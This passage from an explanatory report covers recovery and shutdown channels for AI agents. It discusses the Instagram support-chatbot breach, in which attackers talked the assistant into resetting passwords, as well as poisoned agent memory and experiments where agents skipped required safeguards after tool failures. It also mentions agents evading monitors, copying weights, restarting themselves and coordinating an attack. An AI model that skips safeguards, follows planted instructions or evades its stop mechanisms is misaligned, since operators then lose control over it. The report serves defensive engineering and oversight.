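Outside experts put more emphasis on the model. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, says attackers persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials and cites experts who classed the attack as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that chatbots are as vulnerable to trickery as human support staff. Willison (2026) thought the attack barely qualified as prompt injection because the attackers had simply asked.

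These accounts are compatible. If Meta's explanation is right, a check in ordinary code would have stopped the attackers even if the model believed them. Without that check, they only had to get the model to go along with the request. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The case is little evidence of how well the model could resist a clever argument, because the attackers didn't need one.

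### Why recovery was the easiest way in

A recovery route exists for people who cannot pass the normal login checks, so it has to accept other evidence. If that evidence is easier to fake than a password is to steal, attackers will use the recovery route. A strong Instagram password gave no protection here because the attackers never had to guess it.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login such as a code from the user's phone, did help. The assistant could replace a password but not this second factor, and Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts without one. The attackers reported the same limit, according to Krebs. However, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication.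 Nobody has confirmed how that happened, and it may have involved a different method.

People have tricked human support staff into resetting passwords too. But when an automated assistant has a flaw, everyone can exploit it at once, at any hour and within seconds. The assistant also makes a security decision depend on a conversation, in which an attacker can try different stories until one works.

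Meta could let an assistant help with recovery without letting it decide who owns an account. For example, the reset tool might accept only a username and look up the stored email address itself. Whatever the attacker persuaded the model to believe, the reset link would still go to the owner. A signed operator order works the same way: the model may pass on a request, but ordinary code checks the proof.

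Such a strict tool would fail users who have lost their old email account, and they are among the people who most need help. They would need a different but equally strong proof. Meta had already added an optional selfie video to its recovery process, and it also recognises familiar devices and locations. But a familiar location is only a clue, and the video the attackers released suggests they imitated one.

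The danger is greater if an AI agent's operator relies on a support assistant. A compromised agent could contact the assistant, claim to be an operator who had lost a key and ask to enrol a new one. One model would then be judging another model's claim, and if it accepted the claim, the agent could gain the power to restart itself.

### How many accounts, and what Meta changed

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, which is probably an overestimate. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered, but SecurityWeek notes that the rightful owners may have made some of these resets.

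The filing does not specify whether the total is worldwide, but it probably includes other countries. The filing lists 30 people in Maine, and Meta's letter to Nebraska lists 37 there, or about 20 per million residents in each state. At that rate, the whole US would have only about 7,000 cases.

Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the breach, and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It required a security check for access to the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also promised to add the missing email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) adds that Meta was examining its other chatbots. Android Authority repeated unconfirmed claims from a Telegram channel that Meta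 had only hidden a button and left the flaw in place. Those claims contradict Meta's letter.

The abuse lasted about six weeks before Meta found it, possibly because a thief's reset looks much like a successful recovery. In December, Meta had claimed progress, citing a rise of more than 30% in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada. Such a figure is useful, but it should be read alongside the number of owners who report a reset they didn't request.

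Victims' experiences of getting their accounts back also varied. Wong told Reuters that it took five to ten minutes, while other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

### The outage that shut out the engineers

Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, published an account of its October 2021 outage the next day. During routine maintenance, the company ran a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to catch dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

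A second failure followed from a sensible safety rule. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A site that cannot reach the data centres treats its own connection as faulty and stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet, so that traffic goes elsewhere. This time all the sites lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody could find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

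In the same way, enforcement points that fail closed can all stop at once if their controller breaks down. That may be the safest outcome, provided the people who have to repair the controller can still reach it.

Facebook's engineers lost their normal remote access because it ran over the failed network, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on DNS. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main network is down, had also failed. Facebook did not explain why, but a shared dependency is much more likely than two unrelated failures on the same day.

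The company therefore sent engineers to the data centres, where its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware are designed to resist changes even by someone with physical access. It took extra time to activate the procedures that let people in to work on the machines. Employees also told reporters at the time that their door badges had stopped working, which Facebook's account does not mention. An expert interviewed by Popular Science suspected that the badge system relied on the company's own servers and DNS.

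After reconnecting the backbone, engineers brought services back gradually because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers drew on experience from "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet performance, put the outage at more than seven hours, although other reports put it nearer six.

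Facebook argued that better physical security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable choice for a data centre, where a long outage is expensive but mostly harmless. But an agent that is deleting records or sending payments could do a lot of damage in seven hours.

### Two tests for a recovery channel

The Instagram case suggests that a recovery channel should require stronger proof of identity the more power it gives its user. A channel that can hand over an account should be at least as hard for an impostor to use as the login page it bypasses. A channel that can only stop an agent can therefore require less proof than one that can restart it.

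The Facebook outage suggests that a recovery channel must not be vulnerable to the same failures as the system it rescues. A channel described as "out-of-band" can bypass the model completely and still rely on the same cables, passwords or suppliers as the agent.

Suppose a company runs an agent on a rented cloud server, and its stop button is a web page in the same cloud account. The operator signs in through the company's usual login service, over the company network. The button ends the agent's process without consulting the model, but it still has three weak points:

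| Shared part | If it breaks down | If a compromised agent controls it | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | The operator can't sign in, while the agent continues on a session it already has | The agent removes the operator's access or signs in as the operator | A signing key that the enforcement point verifies itself |
| Network | The order never leaves the office, while the agent continues in the cloud | The agent blocks traffic to the stop page | A phone with a mobile connection, and permission that expires unless the operator renews it |
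| Cloud account | The stop page disappears, while keys the agent has copied elsewhere still work | The agent deletes the stop page or changes who can use it | A stop service in a separate account that the agent cannot access |

The dangerous failures disable the button but leave the agent running. If a power cut takes down both, there is no running agent to stop, though the operator may still need access to repair it.

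Some shared parts are easy to miss. A second cloud account gives little protection if the operator signs in to both accounts through the same login service. A phone on the office Wi-Fi depends on the office network. Emergency instructions may be in a shared folder that nobody can open during an emergency. Facebook's drills suggest that operators could find such problems by disabling each part in turn while a harmless test agent is running, and then trying to stop the agent.

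### Each backup is also an entrance

Adding backup routes makes the operator less likely to be locked out, but gives an impostor more to attack. Suppose that, independently for each route, the route is unavailable a fraction *q* of the time and an impostor has a chance *p* of getting through it in a year. With *n* routes, the operator is locked out a fraction *q*^*n* of the time, and an impostor has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting in within a year.

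If all the routes also depend on one login service that is down a fraction *s* of the time, the operator is locked out for *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*n*. With invented values of 5% for *q*, 1% for *p* and 1% for *s*, the results are:

| Routes | Locked out, independent routes | Locked out, shared login service | Impostor gets in within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1.99% |
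| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.97% |

The second route is valuable in both cases. With a shared login service, the third route reduces lockouts by only about a quarter of a percentage point and raises the risk of a break-in by almost a full point. Removing the shared dependency would improve availability far more than adding another route.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025, reflect the same tension, though they are written for US government services and Meta doesn't have to follow them. NIST uses "out-of-band" for a login method that uses a separate channel to reach a particular device the user holds. It excludes email because someone can read email from any computer with just a password.

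NIST is more lenient about account recovery. A service may email a recovery code, but only to an address it has already validated for that account. Accounts that normally require two factors need more, such as two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login method the user still has, or a repeat of the original identity check. The service must also notify the account holder of the recovery. Requiring a validated address would have been enough to stop the attack on Instagram.

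### Spare keys, other people and physical access

A spare key is the simplest protection against losing the main one. NIST encourages services to let people register more than one login device, so that they seldom need recovery. A spare that the operator enrols in advance can meet the same standard of proof as the original, which an emailed code cannot. The operator should keep it in a different building, since a fire or burglary could otherwise take both. If someone steals a key that is never used, nobody may notice for months. A PIN or fingerprint check makes a stolen key harder to use, and regular drills would reveal that it was missing.

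Giving several people authority means one can still act when another is ill or on holiday, resigns, or loses a device. It makes sense to let any one of them issue a stop order alone, because a forged stop order does less harm than other forged orders.

For restarts, the operator could require any two of three people to approve. The earlier example of signed orders used invented figures, in which each signer is unavailable 5% of the time and each key has about a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. With those figures, if there are only two signers and both must approve, about 10% of restarts are late and the chance that a thief obtains both keys in a year is 0.25%. Adding a third signer reduces late restarts to 0.7% but raises the chance that a thief obtains two keys to 0.7%.

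Under that example's costs, adding a third signer to avoid delays raises the expected yearly cost from about $3,500 to $7,300, because idle time is cheap and a forged restart is very expensive. A better reason to add a third signer is that a key may be permanently lost. If one of only two signers loses their key, nobody can restart the agent until the company enrolls a new key, and it will be under pressure to do that quickly and carelessly.

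Physical access depends least on the network and the login service. Summer Yue used it when she ran to her Mac mini. A remote attacker cannot imitate someone standing in a locked room, though a dishonest employee or a burglar might get in. But physical access is slow, as Facebook found, and a company that rents a cloud server cannot walk into the provider's data centre and unplug it. It is therefore a better backup for repairing a system than for stopping an agent quickly. Permission that expires automatically can stop the agent before anyone arrives.

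An operator who has lost every key needs to enrol a new one, with checks at least as strict as those for the first. The company could check the person's identity face to face, have a second authorised person confirm it, and notify everyone with authority over the agent before the new key starts to work. A day's delay would give the real operator time to object to a false request. The delay is tolerable only if others can still stop the agent during that day, or if the agent has already stopped because its permission expired.

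## Restoring a stopped agent: government guidance and experiments

An agent that has stopped can still be unsafe to restart. A restart clears the running program and usually the current conversation, but the fault may be stored somewhere else. Suppose the mailbox agent from the earlier examples read an email last week with a planted instruction to hide one supplier's complaints, and the operator has only now noticed and stopped it. By this time the fault could be in five places:

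| Place | Example | Why a restart doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that this supplier's complaints need no reply | The harness puts the note back into the context |
| Settings | A mail filter that the agent created | The mail server keeps applying it |
| Credentials | A mail token that is valid for another week | Anyone with a copy can still use it |
| Scheduled jobs | A script that archives mail every night | The operating system runs it without the agent |
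| Other agents | A calendar agent that received the same note | It is still running and can send the note back |

More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services.

### The October 2026 guide

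*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October, is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent does something its operator did not authorise. The practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term that a recent executive order told US agencies to use in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents.

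The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, running it on infrastructure that is discarded after use, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist. They also advise operators to build a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and to decide in advance which situations trigger an automatic response.

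The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or get output from a model that nobody is monitoring, since either would bypass a switch such as Control Room. They also call for shutdown policies that cover cases where a monitor fails or someone has tampered with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That would extend the idea of failing closed to monitoring.

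The guide's definition of a "control incident" leaves out some of the cases operators are most likely to face. The agent's action must be uninstructed, meaning neither the operator nor an attacker told it to act that way. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, and the hijacked mailbox agent would fall outside the definition. This distinction makes sense for statistics, since an agent that followed an attacker's order has a different fault from one that broke a rule unprompted. It is less useful during an emergency, when the operator often can't tell which has happened. Most of the practices would help in both situations.

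A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Between July and October, four AI companies disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of the named victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The co-founder also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor covers the model, harness, computer and network but not accounts and access tokens, which deployed agents use to act on other systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in monitoring accounts and tokens. The agencies tell operators to revoke credentials after an incident, but an operator who hasn't been tracking tokens may not know which ones to revoke.

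NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will update its general incident-response guidance, probably with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

### Seven steps from stop to restart

The agencies' practices for response and recovery, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, can be applied to the mailbox agent in this order:

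1. Stop. The operator cuts off the agent's model output and blocks its tool calls. The agencies also advise pausing similar agents, so the operator pauses the calendar agent.
2. Preserve evidence. The operator copies the agent's memory, settings and conversations, along with time-stamped logs of its tool calls. The agencies include calls that the system refused, which can show what the agent was trying to do.
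3. Revoke credentials. The operator cancels the mail token at the mail server and ends any open sessions. Deleting the agent's own copy of the token would not affect copies elsewhere.
4. Find surviving work. The operator looks for everything created under the agent's identity since the planted email arrived, and finds the filter, the nightly script and the message to the calendar agent.
5. Rebuild. The operator sets up a new environment from verified copies of the harness, tools and settings, and restores or repairs the memory.
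6. Test. The operator checks that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and stop mechanism all work, then replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
7. Authorise the restart. Someone records the decision and the remaining risk. For an agent with dangerous permissions, two people sign the order. Only then does the agent receive new credentials.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends capturing evidence before isolating an agent, because isolation can change or destroy what investigators need. But an agent that is deleting mail can do a lot of damage while the operator copies its disk. The operator can prevent this by freezing the agent's computer with its contents intact, if the system allows it. Otherwise, it is usually better to stop the agent and lose some evidence, since the mail server has its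 own log of what the agent did.

The operator may also have to revoke access before copying all the evidence. If the nightly script is about to run, the operator should cancel its token first. Cancelling a token doesn't normally erase the record of its use, but deletion can destroy evidence. Google Cloud tells customers to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the runtime instance it belongs to, so the operator should first copy anything stored only in that instance. Google recommends disabling a compromised service account, which is an account that programs use to log in. The operator can re-enable the account if they disabled the wrong one.

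Rebuilding works only if the "known-good" copy predates the fault. A backup from yesterday would contain the note the mailbox agent wrote last week. Operators may need copies from much further back. The Mitiga article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. By then, an operator who kept logs and backups for 30 days would have had neither a record of the action nor a clean copy from before it.

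Replaying the incident is an unreliable test because a model may respond differently to the same text. A rebuilt agent that ignores the planted email once may still follow it the next time. A more dependable test sends the recorded tool calls straight to the new controls and checks that they block the harmful ones. This test doesn't depend on how the model responds, but it covers only the calls the agent made during the incident.

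The agencies also warn that repairs after an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For instance, if developers simply trained a model on examples that its monitor had caught, the model might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

### Repairing memory without erasing it

The simplest way to deal with a poisoned memory is to delete all of it, but the mailbox agent would also forget which customers prefer phone calls and how the operator likes mail sorted. A full rollback restores an earlier copy of the memory and repeats the later work without the bad material, which can take a long time. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tested a way to repeat only the affected work.

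The method needs a log of where each memory came from. If the agent read an email, wrote a note about it and later based a second note on the first, the log links all three. Recovery then works as follows:

1. The operator marks the email as suspicious.
2. Software follows the links and revokes every stored memory derived from the email.
3. The software repeats the steps that wrote those memories, leaving out the email. If a revoked note also contained a useful fact from a clean source, this step recovers the fact.
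4. If the software can't repeat the steps safely, it falls back to a full rollback.

Uyar compared this with other methods on eight simulated tasks, each with four sessions. An attacker's file entered memory in the first session, and the agent gathered useful facts in the second. After recovery, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered something useful. Some agents stored separate memories and retrieved them as needed, while others kept a single running summary. For attacks with openly worded instructions, the results were:

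| Method | Attack still works? | Useful memory kept | Model calls, separate memories | Model calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deletion, full reset or revocation without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Full rollback | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

With separate memories, selective replay kept as much as a full rollback and needed about half as many calls. An agent with no recovery still made eight calls in the remaining sessions, so recovery itself added one call with selective replay and nine with a full rollback.

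With a running summary, selective replay had to fall back to a full rollback every time. One bad sentence can influence the whole summary, so there may be no clean part to keep. Agents that compact their conversations may have the same problem, since compaction also summarizes mixed material, so their operators should keep dated copies from before each compaction.

The table comes from a simulation that used fixed rules in place of a language model. Uyar also ran a live test with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weights model, on the two tasks where the method looked strongest. The attack persisted in all six runs without recovery but failed in all six with selective replay, and the agent kept the useful fact in each of those replay runs. In one task, the poisoned agent kept opening a restricted file when asked about travel expenses. Revoking four memories and repeating two writing steps made it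 use the public policy again.

Six successes are encouraging but don't rule out a high failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, a method that failed 39% of the time would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. The runs were three repeats of each of two tasks, so they provide less information than six different tasks would. The live test also didn't include a full rollback, so the comparison of costs comes only from the simulation.

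The method's most important limitation is that it depends on someone identifying the bad source before recovery begins. In the experiments, the software received the correct list of bad sources, usually a single malicious file. The operator of the mailbox agent might have to find one email among thousands. Marking too few sources lets the attack survive, while marking too many makes the agent lose useful memories or repeat more work. Uyar proves that the repaired memory is free of the attacker's influence only if the marked sources include every bad one, the log is complete and the repeated steps always give the same result. A live language model may not meet the last condition. The method also repairs only the agent's stored memory, so the operator has to deal with settings, sent emails and credentials separately.

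### A restored agent that works around its safeguards

A restarted agent may find that some of its tools no longer work. The operator has revoked its old credentials, and a scanning or backup service may still be down. Agents often respond to such failures by trying another way to complete the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studies whether agents keep the original safeguards when they do this. The paper uses "recovery" to mean an agent's own attempt to continue after a tool fails, but the results also bear on what an agent might do after an operator restarts it.

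Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential information before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent could use a different scanner, wait, or skip the scan and upload the report. The researchers tested seven models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and databases. In some runs they made random tools fail, and in others they targeted the safeguard. Nobody gave the agent a malicious instruction. The percentages below exclude nine of the 756 runs, which did not end normally:

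| Condition | Runs in which the agent acted without a required safeguard | Runs in which it dropped the safeguard after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No failures added | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random failures | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Targeted failures | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Many agents skipped safeguards even when everything worked (first row), so failures made an existing problem worse. The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguards in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a safeguard after a failure, it still completed the task, so an operator who checked only for completion would have missed most of these cases.

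Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS to prevent this. The operator's rules state what must be true before a sensitive action, such as "a scan has approved this exact version of the file". The rules don't specify which scanner to use, so the agent can look for another one. When the agent proposes a new plan, ARGUS tries it on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would break a rule.

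A plan that passes may become unsafe before the agent carries it out. Someone might edit the report after the scan, or the operator might revoke the agent's permission. ARGUS links each approved plan to the state of the files and permissions at the time of approval, and allows the agent to submit it only once. When the agent submits the plan, ARGUS compares the current state with the recorded one and tests the plan again. It then rechecks the rules just before each action.

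In a separate experiment with 864 runs, four models worked with no protection, with ARGUS only blocking unsafe actions, or with ARGUS also suggesting how to continue safely. The agents broke the rules in 97 of the 288 unprotected runs and in none of the 576 runs with ARGUS. The researchers then scripted 112 operations that used outdated permissions, and ARGUS rejected every operation.

As with Munirathinam's scanning code, the perfect score follows largely from the design. The barrier worked in these tests, but the results do not show that an operator's rules would be complete or that every action would pass through ARGUS.

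### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

Stopping an agent can be expensive, especially if responders shut down everything because they don't know how far a fault has spread. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that poor visibility into an incident can lead to such excessive suspension. Responders can instead steer the agent, which means keeping it running and guiding it towards an acceptable way to finish.

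The ARGUS experiment provides some evidence that guiding an agent works better than only blocking its unsafe actions. When the safeguard service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. With guidance, it safely completed 21 of 33, though the statistical uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The gains were smaller for the other two models.

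Steering requires a model that understands the guidance and is willing to use it. That is reasonable to expect when the agent's goal and context are sound and it has merely run into an obstacle, but not when planted text has changed the goal or compaction has removed an instruction that the guidance depends on. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents went ahead with unprotected actions in 68 runs even after a tool correctly reported that the required proof was invalid.

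In the ARGUS runs, an agent that ignored the guidance still couldn't carry out the unsafe action, because the barrier didn't depend on its cooperation. At worst, failed guidance left the task unfinished. Without such a barrier, guidance is just another in-band order that a compromised agent may ignore. An operator who suspects compromised reasoning should therefore stop the agent first and consider guidance after restoring it, unless stopping would itself be dangerous.

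### Stand-down drills

Operators can test their stop mechanism before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access any systems. The article recommends that organisations give an agent no access to their systems until it passes the drill.

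It also recommends testing agents together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. A drill with one agent would not show whether another agent could take over its work or restart it.

The article presents the drill partly as a test of whether agents will obey, which is worth measuring but is weak evidence about an agent whose reasoning is compromised. A better test of the stop mechanism would replace the model with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps requesting harmless actions. If the mechanism stops that program, the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The operator could then repeat the drill with the real agents to look for background jobs and messages that the simple program wouldn't create.

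A useful drill would measure these things:

| What to measure | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to a decision to stop | An observer's notes |
| Time from the order to the last model output and tool call | The enforcement point's log |
| Time until other services refuse the agent's credentials | Those services' logs |
| Scheduled jobs, programs and other agents still working | A check of each system the agents could reach |
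| Whether an unauthorised restart order fails | The enforcement point's log |
| Time to restore useful work, and what was lost | Comparison with a copy made before the drill |

FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that exercises record how long containment decisions take and how containment affects the service, and that someone be responsible for correcting each failure. Decision time is easy to leave out because it concerns people. In the article's example from ordinary cybersecurity, an analyst detects an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when the decision to stop took far longer than the alert.

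Small drills can miss connections between systems. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, Matthew Rogers of CISA said of critical infrastructure that organisations can start small but won't know whether a plan works "until you test it for real on your whole system". For AI agents, a full drill might use a copy of the company's systems with fake data and payments. The operator should repeat it after adding a tool or changing the harness, since either could create a route the old drill didn't cover.

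### Legal requirements for stopping an agent

The law does not yet require most of this. The October guide is voluntary, and the agencies state that it isn't legal guidance. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could affect lawsuits and contracts. The guide is strong on testing, and several of its controls work outside the model, but none of the practices in National Law Review's summary verifies who gave a shutdown or restart order. The closest is that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, but a company could follow that advice and still allow an impostor to restart the agent.

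Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal stop requirement. Once the Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The "safe state" condition is valuable for systems that are dangerous to interrupt. But the article doesn't explicitly require the button to work without the model's cooperation or to verify who pressed it. A regulator might expect both, because the Act also requires testing and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but a company would have to work out how those requirements apply to a stop button.

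In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in September. If it passed, a company would need a way to verify that a government shutdown order was real, since a saboteur could forge one. A separate Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Such reports could show how often stop mechanisms fail, but the reporting requirement would not itself oblige suppliers to be able to stop an incident.
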